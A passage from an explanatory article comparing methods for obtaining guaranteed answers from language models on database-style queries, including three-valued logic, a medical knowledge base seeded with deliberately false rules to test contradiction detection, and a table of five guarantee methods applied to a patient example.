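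The logic can also miss certain answers. If the model can neither verify nor refute that Ben has G10, the logic returns "no information" for both "Ben has G10" and "Ben has no G10". It then also returns "no information" for "Ben has G10 or he does not", although this is true in every possible world. SQL's third truth value causes the same error.

In tests with six models, the two-prompt method improved the average F1 score by about 6 points out of 100 over a single true-or-false prompt. But the answer rate fell from 100% to between 50% and 59%, because the system abstained on contradictions and missing information. The best average F1 score was 73.6, so even the definite verdicts contained many errors.

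Allen and colleagues also built a set of 228 statements about medicines, including some deliberately false rules such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". The reasoner derived 712 further statements, and GPT-4o's verdicts exposed 92 contradictions, including one for each of the 25 opioids that the rules implied were non-addictive. The rest of the knowledge base remained usable, which is good evidence that contradictions stay contained. However, the planted errors concerned well-known medical facts, so the test doesn't measure how many errors GPT-4o would miss in subjects it knows less well.

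### The five guarantees applied to Ben

The table applies each method to the question "Who has no G10 diagnosis?", assuming that the clinic's table has no missing rows.

| Method | Likely result for Ben | What the guarantee covers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation for a sound query engine | The answer is Cal, without Ben | Every name returned is a certain answer to the query | The query may contain the wrong code or condition |
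| Agreement among samples | Ben is included, because no sample gives him G10 | Nothing about Ben; agreement only estimates how often the model gives this answer | All samples may share one error |
| Search for a counterexample | A table with G10 in Ben's row shows that he is not a certain answer | The refutation, if the record allows G10 | The search may fail, or someone may exclude G10 as unrealistic |
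| Conformal prediction | A set of codes, probably without G10 | Such sets contain the true code for at least a share 1 − α of similar patients | Ben may be one of the exceptions, or unlike the past patients |
| Logic over a model's judgements | "No information", if the model recognises that it knows nothing about Ben | The conclusions follow from the model's stored verdicts | The model may wrongly rule out G10 |
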